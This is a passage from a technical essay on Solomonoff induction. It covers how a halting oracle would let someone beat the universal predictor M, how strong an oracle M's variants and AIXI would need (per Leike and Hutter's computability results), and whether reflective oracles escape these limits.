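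The defender's reply works only if the oracle's answer about each digit enters the data before the digit does, so that M can copy it. An answer that enters just afterwards doesn't help M predict that digit, and the earlier digits are already in the data.

Lattimore and colleagues did not say how fast the normalised predictor learns to copy in such cases. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that the predictor's squared errors have a finite sum on the bits that a computable pattern determines. Their general bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. The bound grows much more slowly, roughly as the cube of the length, when a reasonably fast program calculates each of those bits from the item just before it. Copying the oracle's answer is a pattern of this kind. If the bound is 50, the predictor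 can miss by 0.1 or more at most 5,000 times, however many digits there are.

The sum of the unsquared errors has no such limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for infinitely many values of N, the total error on some N items is at least proportional to log N/(log log N)². The predictor's log loss on the determined bits is at least as large as its total error there, so its loss on those bits can exceed that of someone who applies the rule directly by more than any fixed amount. The ordinary regret bound still holds because it also counts the loss on the other bits.

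This difficulty arises because M has to predict the oracle's answers as well as the digits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss a variant in which the hypotheses take such inputs as given, and its total error stays below a constant. The proof of the regret bound applies directly to this variant. If "copy the oracle's answer" has a weight of 2^−20, the variant loses at most 20 bits in total over the million digits of omega.

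If the person announces each forecast before the digit appears, the variant can learn to follow the announcements, whatever reasoning produced them, so it doesn't need access to the oracle's answers. A person with a noncomputable mind can therefore gain an unlimited lead over the variant only by keeping some of their forecasts private.

In the private case, the regret bound doesn't determine whether the person's use of the hypercomputer counts as observation or calculation. If it counts as observation, the person beats M only by having more data, and a defender may call the comparison unfair. The same thing can happen in a computable world, where someone who has secretly seen a record of a million coin flips can predict them all while M loses about a million bits. But omega's digits are mathematical facts, and the person used a device to work them out. M's hypotheses can already do a pocket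 calculator's arithmetic, so nobody would say that M lacks evidence because it wasn't given the calculator's output. If using the hypercomputer also counts as calculation, M is worse at reasoning than the person.

### Using an oracle to run M

A person with a halting oracle could also use M itself, which no computable agent can do. They can find M(x) in the same way as the digits of omega, by asking the oracle whether an approximation from below ever exceeds a chosen number. If they start with one half and halve the remaining range each time, they can locate M(x) to within a millionth in 20 questions.

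A forecast takes more questions because it is a ratio of two such numbers, which become very small as the data grow. If M assigns the data so far a probability of about 2^−100, the person needs about 120 questions for each number to compute the forecast to within about a millionth.

In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Leike and Hutter work out how strong an oracle each version of M requires. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the oracles a machine would need to solve them. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate a quantity to any precision if and only if the quantity is limit computable.

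| Version | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| Normalised M | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

A halting oracle is enough to calculate the first two versions, but Leike and Hutter prove that it isn't enough for the third under some choices of universal machine. The third version leaves out programs that stop printing, so calculating it requires knowing whether a program will keep printing bits forever. A halting oracle can determine whether a program will print one more bit, but not whether it will always print another. That takes a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for machines that have a halting oracle.

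Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI isn't limit computable, so a halting oracle would not be enough to run it exactly. A halting oracle would be enough to run a version whose expected reward comes within any chosen margin of the best, because that version doesn't have to determine whether two nearly equal plans are exactly equal in value.

With a halting oracle, people would no longer face Neth's dilemma, because they could adopt M as their prior and calculate its forecasts to any precision. Legg considered giving predictors an oracle but thought this would make them even less realistic, an objection that would not apply if people had one.

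### Why M would no longer be the standard

People with the oracle needed to use M could predict omega. They could also calculate M's forecasts and produce the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which M assigns the lower probability. Yudkowsky had treated such sequences as exceptional, but anyone with the oracle could produce one. Over a million rounds, M's loss would be about a million bits or more, while the person who produced the sequence could predict every bit. In the dollar game, that person could win a dollar per round from a player who relied on M.

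Someone with an oracle might try to improve M's forecasts by adding the oracle's answers to its data. This works for omega if they ask about the right digit each time. It doesn't work against an opponent who also has an oracle, because the opponent can calculate M's forecast with those answers included and then choose the other bit.

The natural standard for people with the halting oracle is a larger mixture of every hypothesis that a machine with the oracle can approximate from below. It stays within a constant of any forecaster that uses the oracle, on any data. But Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument also applies to forecasters that use the oracle. For each one, there is a sequence on which it does no better than guessing but which another such forecaster predicts perfectly. So no forecaster that uses the oracle can serve as the new standard, and running the larger mixture would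 take a stronger oracle.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore has a counterpart at each level of computing power. Whatever people can compute, some mixture keeps up with all of them, whether or not their world is computable by the same means. But M is that mixture only if people have nothing more powerful than Turing machines. If they had a halting oracle, they could achieve more, and M's shortfall would grow without limit.

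*Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. It says whether a machine will output a 1 with a probability above some number, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly that number. This randomness avoids the usual contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output a 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the machine outputs a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

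A version of M built on a reflective oracle could include among its hypotheses every machine that uses the oracle and still be one of those machines, so it could predict a world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports proofs that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects and that some are limit computable. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider a reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But the approach only protects against opponents who use the same oracle. If the reflective oracle is limit computable, someone with a halting oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts and choose the less likely bit every time.
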